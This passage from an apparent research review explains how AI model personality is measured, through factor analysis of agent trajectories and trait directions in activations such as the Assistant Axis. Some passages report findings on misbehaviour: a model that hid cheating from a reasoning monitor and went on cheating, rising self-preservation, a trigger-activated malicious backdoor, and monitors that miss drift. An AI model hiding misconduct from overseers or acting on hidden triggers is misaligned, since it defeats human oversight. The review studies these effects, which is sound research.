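| Revises the plan after an error | 0.8 | 0 | 0.566 | 0.566 |
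| Thanks the user | 0 | 0.7 | 0.495 | −0.495 |
| Writes "we" | 0 | 0.7 | 0.495 | −0.495 |

As in the coordinate model, the correlation between two behaviours is the sum of the products of their loadings. The two planning behaviours correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.64 and the two friendly ones at 0 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A planning behaviour and a friendly one correlate at 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.

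In practice, researchers know the correlations and have to find the loadings. To do this they need each behaviour's communality, which is the share of its variance that comes from the factors. Stating a plan has a loading of 0.8, so its communality is 0.8² = 0.64, and the other 0.36 is chance or something peculiar to that behaviour. But the communalities depend on the loadings, so researchers start from a guess and repeat the calculation until the numbers stop changing. The usual first guess is the share of a behaviour's variance that can be predicted from the other behaviours, here 0.64² = 0.41. The next rounds give 0.52, 0.58 and 0.61, and the estimate settles at 0.64, whose square root is the loading of 0.8.

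Two behaviours per factor are too few. A correlation of 0.64 would also fit loadings of 0.9 and 0.71, and the calculation gives 0.8 for both only because it starts from the same guess for each. With three or more behaviours per factor, the correlations can determine each loading separately.

Rotating the axes leaves the fit exactly the same, so no measure of fit can be used to choose between the two pairs of axes. On the rotated axes, the planning behaviours still correlate at 0.566 × 0.566 + 0.566 × 0.566 = 0.64, the friendly ones at 0.495 × 0.495 + (−0.495) × (−0.495) = 0.49, and a planning behaviour with a friendly one at 0.566 × 0.495 − 0.566 × 0.495 = 0.

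However, the turned axes would suit different names. A model scores high on P if it both plans and is friendly, so someone might call P "engaged". Q separates models that plan but aren't friendly from models that are friendly but don't plan, so someone might call it "businesslike". A model that scores +1 on planful and +1 on friendly scores 1.41 on P and 0 on Q. Both descriptions give it the same expected value for stating a plan, 0.8, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.566 × 1.41, and the same distance from every other model. So once the number of factors is settled, the data determine the space and the models' relative positions in it, but the choice of named axes is partly a matter of convention.

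Zhao and colleagues chose their axes with varimax, which favours factors on which each behaviour loads either strongly or hardly at all. It squares the loadings, divides them by the communalities, and maximises the variance of the results within each factor. In the example, the values for planful are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which have a variance of 0.25, and friendly has the same variance. On P and Q, all the values are 0.5 and the variance is 0, so varimax selects planful and friendly. These axes are easier to name, but that is not evidence that a model has a separate mechanism for planning. Stronger evidence would come from outside the table, for example if further training changed the planning behaviours but not the friendly ones.

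Varimax keeps the axes at right angles. Other rules, such as oblimin, let the axes meet at other angles so that the factors can correlate. This is often more realistic, because human traits are rarely fully independent, but it adds another choice that researchers cannot settle by comparing how well the solutions fit the data.

The weights for the scores come from the loadings and the correlations. In the example, each planning behaviour has a weight of 0.8 ÷ (1 + 0.64) = 0.49 for the planful score. A model that is 1 SD above the mean on both behaviours has a planful score of 0.98. This score is an estimate, because nobody observes the factor itself.

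### How principal component analysis differs

Researchers also often use principal component analysis to replace many columns with a few axes. It finds the directions with the most total variance, including variance that is due to chance or specific to one behaviour. Factor analysis is designed to explain only the variance that behaviours share.

In the four-behaviour example, the first two components have loadings of 0.91 and 0.86, where the factors have 0.8 and 0.7. The components account for 78% of the variance, compared with 57% for the factors. But multiplying the planning loadings on the component gives an implied correlation of 0.82, when the real one is 0.64. Components therefore summarise the table better than factors do, but explain the correlations less well. The difference shrinks when many behaviours load on each axis, but percentages from the two methods are still not directly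 comparable. Lu and colleagues wanted a compact summary, so they used components to find the main directions among 240 traits in a network's internal activity.

### From 345,667 trajectories to 79 behaviours

Zhao and colleagues collected trajectories from 21 public benchmarks covering 12 kinds of task, including software engineering, web browsing and customer dialogue. They discarded 63,485 runs by models outside their target set, many of them special-purpose fine-tunes, and 18,294 records that contained only a result. Further filters, mostly for runs that were too short, left 213,796. They then dropped models that had done only one kind of task, and kept at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task and harness (the software that runs the agent). This left 27,803 runs.

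Just over half of these (14,296) come from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work at a command line. The resulting traits may therefore describe such agents better than assistants in conversation.

The researchers took 211 functional measurements of each run and 107 measurements of its word use. For the functional measurements, GPT-OSS-120B picked up to three short quotes from every step and assigned each to one of ten kinds of act, such as planning, reasoning or executing. From the 1.86 million labelled quotes, the researchers calculated how common each kind was, which kinds occurred together, which followed which, and at what stage of the run they appeared. To measure word use, they removed code and file paths and then ran LIWC-22, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns, politeness and certainty.

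Of these 318 measurements, 179 gave repeatable results within a task. Of those, 118 also carried over between tasks, and 79 of the 118 distinguished models well enough in single runs. Linguistic measurements, which track word use, passed all three tests much more often (48 of 107) than functional ones, which track action (31 of 211). The best measurement was use of the word "we", with 49% of its variance between models.

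### The six factors

The researchers analysed the functional and linguistic measurements separately. Both sets were suitable for factor analysis, with a KMO of 0.89 for the functional set and 0.70 for the linguistic set. Based on parallel analysis, they kept two functional factors and four linguistic ones.

| Factor | Share of variance | What raises the score | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
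|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | 43% of functional | Stating the next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | 35% of functional | Analysing each observation before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
| Talkative | 28% of linguistic | Full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5.1 Codex |
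| Responsible | 19% of linguistic | "We", "you", "please", "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 27B, Qwen3.7 Plus |
| Energetic | 17% of linguistic | First-person narration with cheerful interjections | DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | 7% of linguistic | "Not", "never", "all", "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.6 |

Together, the factors explain 78% of the functional variance and 71% of the linguistic variance. These figures cover only differences between models' averages on the 79 selected behaviours, so they don't measure how well the six scores predict what an agent does in a given run.

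The functional figure is also high partly because the measurements overlap. Twenty of the 31 count planning or reasoning steps in some way, such as the share of planning in the middle of a run or the chance that planning follows execution. A model that plans more will tend to score higher on all the planning counts, so the planful factor is close to a single count measured in many ways.

That count depends on how GPT-OSS-120B labels planning. In a check of 56 steps, it labelled planning in 22, while a human annotator labelled it in 11. Agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.22 for planning and 0.30 for all ten kinds of act together. The check was small and used only one annotator, so the true agreement could be much higher or lower.

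The researchers named the factors after seeing the loadings, and some of the names suggest more than the data contain. The "responsible" factor measures politeness and writing as if alongside the reader. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's very high score on it reflects the model's use of "we" and "please", so it isn't evidence that the model will be careful with a user's files. The "talkative" factor measures the form of a model's sentences, not how much it writes.

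### Leaving out one task at a time

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the factors depended on any one kind of task by removing each of the 12 kinds in turn and repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of behaviours and the number of factors. They compared the old and new factors using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two factors have loadings in the same proportions and 0 when their loadings are unrelated. By convention, 0.95 or more means the factors are the same.

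The two functional factors reappeared every time, with a congruence of at least 0.97. The linguistic analysis was less stable. It gave four factors in only six of the 12 repetitions, and three, five or six in the others. The absolutist factor disappeared when dialogue was missing, and its congruence fell to 0.61 without software engineering and 0.76 without science. The congruence of the other three linguistic factors never fell below 0.86.

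The published scores list Claude Opus 4.5 twice, once with a release date in its name and once without. These are probably the same model, measured twice by accident. The two entries differ by 0.3 to 0.7 SDs on five factors, but by about 3 SDs on absolutist, where one scores 2.38 and the other −0.66. If they are one model, its absolutist score is almost useless, and small gaps between models on the other factors are weak evidence of real differences.

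### Success, release date and self-report

Planfulness is the only factor that correlates positively and significantly with task success (0.38). It also tends to be higher in newer models, with a correlation of 0.42 with release date. Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness directly aids success, but newer models may plan more and be better at the tasks for other reasons. If success and release date correlated at 0.6, for example, the correlation between planfulness and success among models of the same age would be only about 0.18. Instructing the same model to plan more or less would better test whether planning aids success.

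Most of the other factors have declined in newer models. The responsible factor has the strongest correlation with release date (−0.68), followed by energetic (−0.53), talkative (−0.36) and deliberate (−0.24). The researchers attribute this to training for agentic work, which may reward terse execution over conversation. The responsible factor also correlates negatively with success (−0.31). Courtesy is unlikely to make agents fail, but older models are more courteous and presumably less capable, which could explain the correlation.

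The factors correlate only weakly with models' self-reports on Big Five questionnaires. The mean absolute correlation across all pairs of a factor and a trait is 0.11, and none of the correlations is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Planful and conscientiousness should go together, but they correlate at only 0.12. Responsible and agreeableness correlate at −0.20, although the expected correlation is positive. Both values are below Mischel's figure of about 0.30 for people. Part of the shortfall may come from the questionnaires, which barely distinguish default models, and part from factor names that match the Big Five traits only loosely.

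### Related models and rare behaviour

Eighty models are a small sample for factor analysis, and they are far from independent. They come from only 11 developers, and 32 of them are from OpenAI or Anthropic. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so two unrelated habits can correlate just because one company's models have both. Of the 18 OpenAI models, 15 score below zero on planful, so that axis may partly separate OpenAI's style from other developers' styles. Repeating the analysis with one developer left out at a time would test this, much as leaving out one task tested the dependence on tasks.

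A few unusual models can also affect how the axes correlate. Zhao and colleagues analysed actions and words separately, so the functional factors could correlate with the linguistic ones. In the published scores, deliberate and talkative correlate at about 0.6, and roughly two thirds of that correlation comes from six models released in 2024: GPT-4o, DeepSeek V2.5, Qwen2.5 72B and three Llama models. The six axes are therefore not all at right angles, and straight-line distances between models double-count whatever deliberate and talkative have in common.

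The method is weakest for rare behaviour, which is often what matters for safety. Suppose half the models never delete a user's files without permission and the other half do it in one run out of 500. The sample has about 350 runs per model, so a model from the second half would have a 50% chance of never doing it in the sample. The variance between models would be 0.001² = 0.000001 and the variance within them about 0.001, so about 0.1% of the variance would lie between models. Zhao and colleagues required at least 10%, so their filter would remove this behaviour even though it completely separates the safe models from the unsafe ones.

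### Axes from conversations and altered copies

A researcher who has too few models for a factor analysis can analyse many conversations with one model instead. *Persona Cartography* used 2,500 conversations with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each had 15 turns, with a simulated user who had one of 25 personalities and followed one of 100 scripts. After each conversation, the model answered 72 questions with two possible answers each. The factor analysis then used these answers, with one row per conversation.

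They found four factors and named them tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. The items within each factor were reasonably consistent with each other, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.72 and 0.87. The factors partly reappeared with other models.

Every row came from Llama, so these factors describe how its behaviour changes with the user and the subject. A user who asks for explanations will get a more didactic assistant, so a didacticism factor could appear even if all assistants were equally didactic on average. The data are also questionnaire answers, which makes them closer to self-report than the trajectory counts are. But the factors are good candidates for axes that distinguish models, and testing them would only require similar conversations with many assistants.

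Researchers can also create their own population of models by altering a single model in different ways. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3.5-9B, both with and without post-training, and with the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They increased one trait at a time through a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, training on 50 example answers, or reinforcement learning with an LLM judge's score as the reward. For some traits, they also trained in the opposite direction. The judge then rated every altered version on every trait. The factor analysis used 19 traits and 73 to 89 versions of each model.

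Three factors accounted for about half the variance:

- Narcissism, claims of superintelligence, appetite for risk and power-seeking, all with loadings above 0.8. Sycophancy belonged here too (0.73).
- Agreeableness (0.88) and care for the user (0.83), as opposed to punitiveness (−0.68).
- Honesty-humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78) and rule-based ethics (0.75).

All three axes reappeared in each model, with a congruence of at least 0.92. This is good evidence that the pattern is not peculiar to one network, although two of the three networks are versions of the same model. The training examples may also have created some of the correlations because, as Hunter and colleagues point out, an answer written to show one trait usually hints at others.

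Self-preservation was only weakly related to any of the factors, with a loading of just −0.07 on the one where the researchers placed it. A developer who tracked a model's position on these three axes would therefore learn almost nothing about its self-preservation. Yet of the worrying traits, self-preservation increased most often when the researchers elicited harmless traits.

### How many dimensions there are

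Studies of language models have found anywhere from one axis to seven or more. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the studies varied and measured.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. That factor measures ability, so it doesn't conflict with finding several personality factors. But studies differ in how many ability factors they find. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also used parallel analysis and kept five factors in a different set of benchmark scores.

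| Study | Rows of the table | Columns of the table | Axes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 80 models | Acts and word use in agents' runs | 2 + 4 |
| Contreras | Runs of 25 models | Questionnaire items about assistant habits | 5 |
| *Persona Cartography* | 2,500 conversations with one model | 72 two-option questions | 4 |
| Hunter and colleagues | 73–89 versions of each model | 19 traits rated by a judge | 3 |
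| Suh and colleagues | Story writers | Probabilities of 100 adjectives | 5 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | Scores on ten benchmarks | 1 |

The choice of columns can increase the number of factors as well as limit it. If a researcher adds ten rewordings of one question, those ten will correlate with one another and may form their own factor.

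The same questionnaire can give different numbers of factors for different models. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) used several models to generate answers to a survey about how students manage their own learning. The survey was designed around five dimensions, but parallel analysis gave four factors for Gemini, five each for Claude and Mistral, six for GPT and seven for Llama.

The result also depends on the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. The same study tried the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra factors. For every model except GPT, the criterion kept improving up to ten factors, the maximum allowed. In Contreras's study, parallel analysis gave 19 factors, many of them small and apparently due to the method. He instead compared solutions with five to nine factors for fit, replication and whether they made sense, and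 kept five. That was a reasonable choice, but another researcher could have kept a different number.

A table with 80 models can have at most 79 independent axes, however many behaviours it contains, and parallel analysis will keep only the few that explain more variation than chance would. The six factors are therefore the broad differences found among these models in this kind of work. A larger and more varied sample could reveal more factors without contradicting this result.

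### A thousand dimensions

Africa and Irving, of the organisation Resolution, think the useful number of dimensions may be much larger. In *Thousand-dimensional structure* (2026), they start from the problem of making a very capable AI system safe. Current models have trillions of parameters, and nobody could specify the right value of each. If models instead differed only on one axis from good to evil, developers would just have to get that one right. Africa and Irving hope for something in between, perhaps a thousand dimensions that describe how different parts of a model's behaviour are linked.

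They expect such links because the same links exist in the training text. Someone who writes malicious code may well be malicious in other ways, so a model that predicts text well learns to predict these behaviours together. Further training on one can bring out the others. If developers understood these links, they might be able to get a model's character right with less training data, and that data might not need to be as accurate.

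The figure of a thousand is a hope, not an estimate from data. It is compatible with finding three or six factors, because a few broad factors can coexist with many narrow ones, as they do in human personality. But the studies so far could not have confirmed it, because a factor analysis would need more than a thousand distinct rows to find a thousand axes, and far more to estimate them well. There aren't that many independently trained models, so the rows would have to be personas or altered copies, as in the experiments of Hunter and colleagues.

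Africa and Irving worry that even a good map of a thousand dimensions could fail once developers train against it, because bad behaviour might move into another thousand that nobody measures. This could happen because training that improves only the scores does not limit the error term in the coordinate equation. A harmful behaviour with loadings near zero could therefore become more common while the model's position looks ideal. Self-preservation would be such a behaviour in the three-factor space.

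In one study, developers penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model learned to hide those signs and went on cheating. This result is cited in support of "gentle measurement", which means keeping training pressure away from the measurements people rely on to see what a model is doing. For a trait space, a developer could train on some behaviours and keep others only for checking. This would help only if the behaviours held back included the ones the problem had moved to.

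How well changing a persona's traits can prevent harmful behaviour also depends on how much of the model's behaviour comes from the persona. Marks and colleagues leave open the possibility that the network has some agency of its own, separate from the persona. If it does, the model could still behave harmfully after the persona's traits are changed.

The axes may also change as models improve. Africa and Irving argue that the structure learned in pre-training reflects human-level behaviour, so a superintelligent system cannot have the same structure, and further training might erase it. They are somewhat reassured that each stage of training builds on the last, since developers use a model's own output to train it further. A good starting position might then lead to a good final one, but only if the path between them remains predictable once models exceed human ability.

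## Reading trait positions from a model's internal activations

Factor analysis of recorded behaviour uses what models write and do. Researchers who have a model's weights can also try to infer its traits from its activations, the numbers the network computes while it writes.

### What activations are

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (3,584 of them in Qwen 2.5-7B), and passes the vector through a series of layers. Each layer updates the vector, partly with information from earlier tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the final version. These vectors are the model's activations. The weights stay the same after training, but the activations change with each token and conversation.

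A list of 3,584 numbers is also a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. Researchers who study these networks usually hold that particular directions in the space correspond to properties, and that a point's position along a direction shows how strongly the property is present (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). A trait direction is a direction that corresponds to having more or less of a trait.

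In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed the standard way of finding trait directions. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen's team found directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two small open models, and later added optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. The directions also predicted how further training on a narrow task would change a model's personality.

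### Extracting a direction

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used this method to find a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. They proceeded as follows:

1. They prepared five instructions that called for altruistic answers and five that called for the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as giving to charity and helping coworkers.
2. Qwen answered every dilemma under every instruction, which gave 500 combinations.
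3. An LLM judge rated each answer for altruism from 0 to 100. The researchers kept a pair of answers only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the other one less than 50.
4. They recorded the activations at layer 20 of 28 and averaged them over all the tokens of each answer.
5. They subtracted the average for the non-altruistic answers from the average for the altruistic ones.

The result is the trait direction v:

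v = mean activation of altruistic answers − mean activation of non-altruistic answers

Both sets of answers deal with the same dilemmas, so most of what the activations contain about charity or coworkers should cancel out.

To score a new piece of text, researchers run it through the model, average its activations into one vector h, and project h onto v:

projection = (h · v) ÷ |v|

Here h · v means multiplying each number in h by the corresponding number in v and adding up the results. |v| is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Some researchers don't divide by |v|, which only changes the unit.

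Suppose activations had just two numbers, and the altruistic answers averaged (6, 3) and the non-altruistic ones (2, 0). Then v = (4, 3), and its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5. A new answer with the activation (5, 1) has a projection of (5 × 4 + 1 × 3) ÷ 5 = 4.6. The non-altruistic average has a projection of 1.6 and the altruistic average 6.6, so the new answer is 60% of the way from the non-altruistic average to the altruistic one.

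An answer at (2, 5) would also have a projection of 4.6, although it is as far from (5, 1) as the two averages are from each other. The projection ignores any difference at right angles to v. A real model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so two answers with the same altruism score can differ in thousands of other directions.

The method fails if the model refuses to act out the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract directions for 53 traits from two open models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, would not produce answers when the instructions contained the word "evil", so there was nothing to average. The researchers instead extracted the direction from a version of the model with further training, and that direction also worked in the original model. This workaround takes extra effort, and it is needed for the traits that a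 safety team would most want to monitor.

### Whether projections follow the trait

Sun and Zhang tested their altruism direction on six economic games, including one where the model decides how much of $100 to give to a stranger. Altruistic instructions raised both the judge's altruism ratings and the projections. Selfish instructions gave about the same ratings and projections as no instructions. Qwen may be self-interested by default in these games, or selfishness may have its own direction instead of being the negative end of altruism. In the second case, a low projection would mean only an absence of altruism.

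Other studies also found that projections rise with the trait. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), a language model wrote system prompts that called for a trait at five strengths, and the projections rose roughly linearly with strength. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) examined a model trained to behave maliciously only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The trigger raised both the projection onto the "evil" direction and the judge's ratings, and both stayed near their usual levels without it.

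In these experiments, an instruction or a trigger changes both the activations and the behaviour, so the two can correlate even if the direction plays little part in producing the behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) provides an example from outside personality. It tests a direction that distinguishes gambling scenarios in which a gain or loss is final from those in which it exists only on paper. A projection onto this direction one standard deviation higher went with a bet 84 Swiss francs larger. After allowing for differences between the kinds of prompt, the figure fell to 5 francs, which could easily be chance. Within matched pairs of prompts, changes in the projection correlated at only 0.07 with changes in the bet and at 0.00 with changes in risk-taking.

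A better test of a trait direction would keep the prompt the same and let the answers vary. If answers with higher projections also show more of the trait, the direction contains information beyond the prompt's instructions.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied how the characters a model can play relate to one another, which directions for single traits do not show. They looked for the main axes among these characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles and combined each prompt with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge sorted the answers by whether the model played the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, they averaged the activations from full and partial performances separately and dropped any group with fewer than ten answers, which left 377 to 463 vectors per model.

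They then applied principal component analysis to these vectors and repeated the procedure with 240 traits, using opposing instructions for each. The table shows how many components they needed to account for 70% of the variance.

| Model | Roles | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | 7 |

These numbers are small for hundreds of roles, although 19 is much larger than 4. The models agree on only some of the components. The individual numbers in one model's activations don't correspond to those in another's, so Lu and colleagues compared where the roles fall along each component. For the first component, the correlation is above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second, it is 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. For the third, it is 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's component is almost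 unrelated to both. The trait components are more consistent, with correlations of at least 0.70 for each of the first three.

The first role component runs from fantastical to assistant-like characters, and the first trait component similarly separates traits such as flippant and bitter from traits such as conscientious and calm. The researchers located the default assistant by having each model answer the same questions without playing a role. The assistant was 3% of the full range from one extreme on the first role component, but 27–50% from the nearer extreme on the next nine, so it was unusual on only the first of these ten components.

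Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the fully played roles. They compare it with the first component by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The similarity was above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models. They recommend their definition over the first component because another model's first component might measure something else.

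The axis barely distinguishes one default assistant from another, but the traits closest to each assistant differ. Gemma's include calm and methodical, Qwen's include pensive and educational, and Llama's include patient and diplomatic.

The main axes may come from pre-training. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the version of Gemma without post-training, the first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the originals. But they fed this version answers written by the post-trained Gemma, so the result shows that both versions represent the same text similarly. It doesn't show that the version without post-training would produce the same range of characters itself.

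The role components also accounted for only 19.4–33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model, across 18,777 responses to real users. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and grammar of the text. Some of the variance along the role components may not reflect personality either, since a change of subject can also move activations in these directions.

### Drift during conversations

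Because every response has a projection, researchers can track a model's position through a conversation. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. For each subject, they created five users with 20 topics each and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Another language model wrote the user's messages, and the model under test had no system prompt. At each turn, the researchers averaged the response activations across conversations and projected the average onto the Assistant Axis.

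The models stayed in the assistant's usual range during coding and writing. They moved far towards the other end when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. All three models did this, whichever of three language models played the user.

A model's position depended mainly on what the user had just written, although "drift" suggests a gradual slide. The content of the latest message predicted 53–77% of the variance in the next response's position, but only 10% of the variance in how far that position had moved from the previous response's. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models close to the assistant. Demands that a model describe its inner experience moved them away, as did personal disclosures by distressed users.

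Ordinary requests can also reverse the movement. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play an information broker who arranges insider trading, and Qwen gave unethical advice. After several requests for straightforward explanations, Qwen returned to the assistant's range. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the reruns.

Distance from the assistant moderately predicts harmful behaviour. The researchers gave each model a role and an unrelated question, then asked something harmful in the next turn. The first answer's projection onto the assistant axis correlated at 0.39–0.52 with how often the second answer was harmful, which is 15–27% of the variance. Answers near the assistant end were rarely followed by harmful ones. Further away, the rate of harmful answers depended on which character the model was playing. Angels and demons were about equally far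 from the assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers. A monitor that used only this axis would therefore flag both about equally.

A shift along the axis may also accompany a change in behaviour without causing it. *Social Priors* (2026) further trained copies of a model on descriptions of how AI users behave. All the copies moved away from the original along the Assistant Axis, and the copy with antisocial training moved furthest. When the researchers limited this movement, the copies still endorsed what they had learned. In a test of generosity, the prosocial copy's average transfer fell from $5.78 to $5.55. The antisocial copy's fell from $4.01 to $3.29, although the limit kept it closer to the assistant.

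Models may not stay as stable in long agentic work as they did in the coding conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations in long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially, mostly in tone and in how they talked about their identity. Some changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Replacing the earlier part of the session with a summary did not reliably restore the original persona. Lu and colleagues used conversations of at most 15 turns and measured activations instead of behaviour, so both results can be right.

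### Placing a default model between two extremes

A projection has no natural unit, and its size depends on the network. Comparing how extraverted two models are therefore requires a common scale. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) proposes one called Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI).

They have the model answer questions under three kinds of instruction: to show a trait, to avoid it, and a neutral one. A judge scores the first two sets of answers from 0 to 100. The researchers then calculate how far the neutral activations lie along the line from "avoid" to "show":

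weight = [(neutral − avoid) · (show − avoid)] ÷ [(show − avoid) · (show − avoid)]

trait score = judged score for "avoid" + weight × (judged score for "show" − judged score for "avoid")

In the two-dimensional example, an answer at (5, 1) was 60% of the way between the averages, so its weight is 0.6. If the judge scored the two extremes 20 and 90, the trait score would be 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 62. The judge never scores the neutral answers.

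Ma and colleagues measured the Big Five in three small open models with ten sets of prompts. PVNI scores varied less between sets than scores from questionnaires or from direct judging of the neutral answers. The standard deviation of Qwen 2.5-7B's extraversion score was 2.5 with PVNI, 10.5 with a 50-item questionnaire and 15.3 with direct judging. Writing the instructions in Chinese instead of English changed each of Qwen's scores by less than half a point.

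Some of this stability comes from the formula. Ma and colleagues restrict the weight to between 0 and 1, so the score cannot fall outside the two judged extremes. With English instructions, those extremes were 80.5 and 98.5 for Qwen's agreeableness, so the score could vary by at most 18 points, whatever the neutral activations were. The lower extreme is also oddly high for a model instructed to be disagreeable. Either Qwen hardly followed the instructions or the judge was very lenient.

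Stable scores can still be wrong, and the published figures give some reason for concern. The table compares PVNI with direct judging, averaged over the ten sets.

| Trait | Qwen 2.5-7B, PVNI | Llama 3 8B, PVNI | Qwen 2.5-7B, judged directly | Llama 3 8B, judged directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 83.6 | 94.1 | 82.5 | 96.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 87.6 | 86.6 | 90.5 | 97.7 |
| Extraversion | 42.9 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 39.3 |
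| Agreeableness | 93.4 | 95.8 | 93.3 | 95.3 |
| Neuroticism | 36.5 | 32.1 | 28.8 | 12.1 |

The two methods rank the models differently on extraversion and conscientiousness. Their scores for Llama's neuroticism also differ by 20 points, far more than either score varied between prompt sets. The direct score is a closer measure of how neurotic Llama's answers are.

Ma and colleagues defend the validity of PVNI by correlating each model's five PVNI scores with its five directly judged scores. The correlations are 0.948 for Qwen and 0.990 for Llama. But each is based on only five pairs of scores, and both models are high on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and lower on the other two traits. Any two profiles with this shape will correlate strongly. Qwen's PVNI scores correlate more strongly with Llama's directly judged scores, at 0.978, than with Qwen's own. So the reported correlations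 do not show that PVNI can distinguish one model's personality from another's.

One possible cause of the errors is that the neutral answers lie well away from the line between the extremes. An answer at (2, 5) in the two-dimensional example would also score 62, although it might be nothing like a mixture of altruistic and selfish answers. In a preprint of their paper, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the neutral point may be off the line, especially when a trait's effects are curved or depend strongly on context.

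### Fitting a direction to graded scores

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) looked for directions that match intermediate levels of the Big Five traits, since opposed instructions produce only extremes. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, and explain each answer in character. This gave five trait scores and a description for every character. They then put the descriptions into prompts, asked the model ten general questions, and recorded its activations.

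For each trait and layer, they averaged the activations of all the characters with the same score and fitted a linear regression:

trait score = w · activation + b

The list of weights w is the trait direction, and b is a constant. Researchers call a fitted equation of this kind a linear probe. Fitting it finds the direction that best predicts the score, which may be quite different from the direction in which activations vary most. Frising and Balcells found that the directions of greatest variance were largely unrelated to the traits.

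A good fit to the characters is weak evidence that such a probe works. Each trait has ten items answered from 1 to 5, so there are only 41 possible totals. The regression has thousands of weights, so it can fit the averages almost perfectly even if the scores are random. Frising and Balcells therefore tested the directions on new material by putting adjectives into a prompt and projecting the resulting activations onto them. Adjectives typical of people high on a trait separated cleanly from those typical of people low on it, most clearly in the middle and later layers.

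The test shows that the probes respond to descriptions of personality outside the original questionnaire, but not that they can measure the personality of an assistant that has been given no description to follow. The trait scores also came from Llama itself, so if its score for Tony Soprano's anxiety is wrong, the direction for emotional stability will contain the same error. Adding the directions to the activations had little effect on open-ended answers.

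The five directions were nearly at right angles to one another, but this does not establish that the traits are independent in the model's behaviour. In a space with 8,192 dimensions, as in Llama 3.3 70B, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.01, so near-right angles are expected by default.

### How the axes depend on the researcher's choices

A trait direction is derived from a model using a list of roles, a set of questions and a chosen layer, and changing any of these can change the direction.

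The main axes depend heavily on the list of roles or traits used. Lu and colleagues included many ghosts, prophets and other fantastical figures, so it is unsurprising that their first component separates these from office workers. The main axes among the 385 trait scales of *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* were competence (37% of the variance) and warmth (22%). Both results can be accurate for their own lists. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds its own direction from assistant to role-play, and therefore uses it only as a measuring scale, not as the one true axis.

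Similar methods for extracting a trait direction can give noticeably different results. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) contrasted the assistant with five random roles from the far end of the published Assistant Axis, and the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.831 with the published one, an angle of about 34 degrees. The study also extracted the direction separately in different languages. Similarity to the English direction was 0.918 for languages with plenty of training text but only 0.713 for those with little. In languages with little training text, an English axis would therefore register only about 71% of a movement along the assistant direction, and a monitor with a threshold set in English could miss drift.

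*ORBIT* (2026) found that the same two trait directions could be almost at right angles in one layer and strongly opposed in another. A claim that two traits are independent in a model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer.

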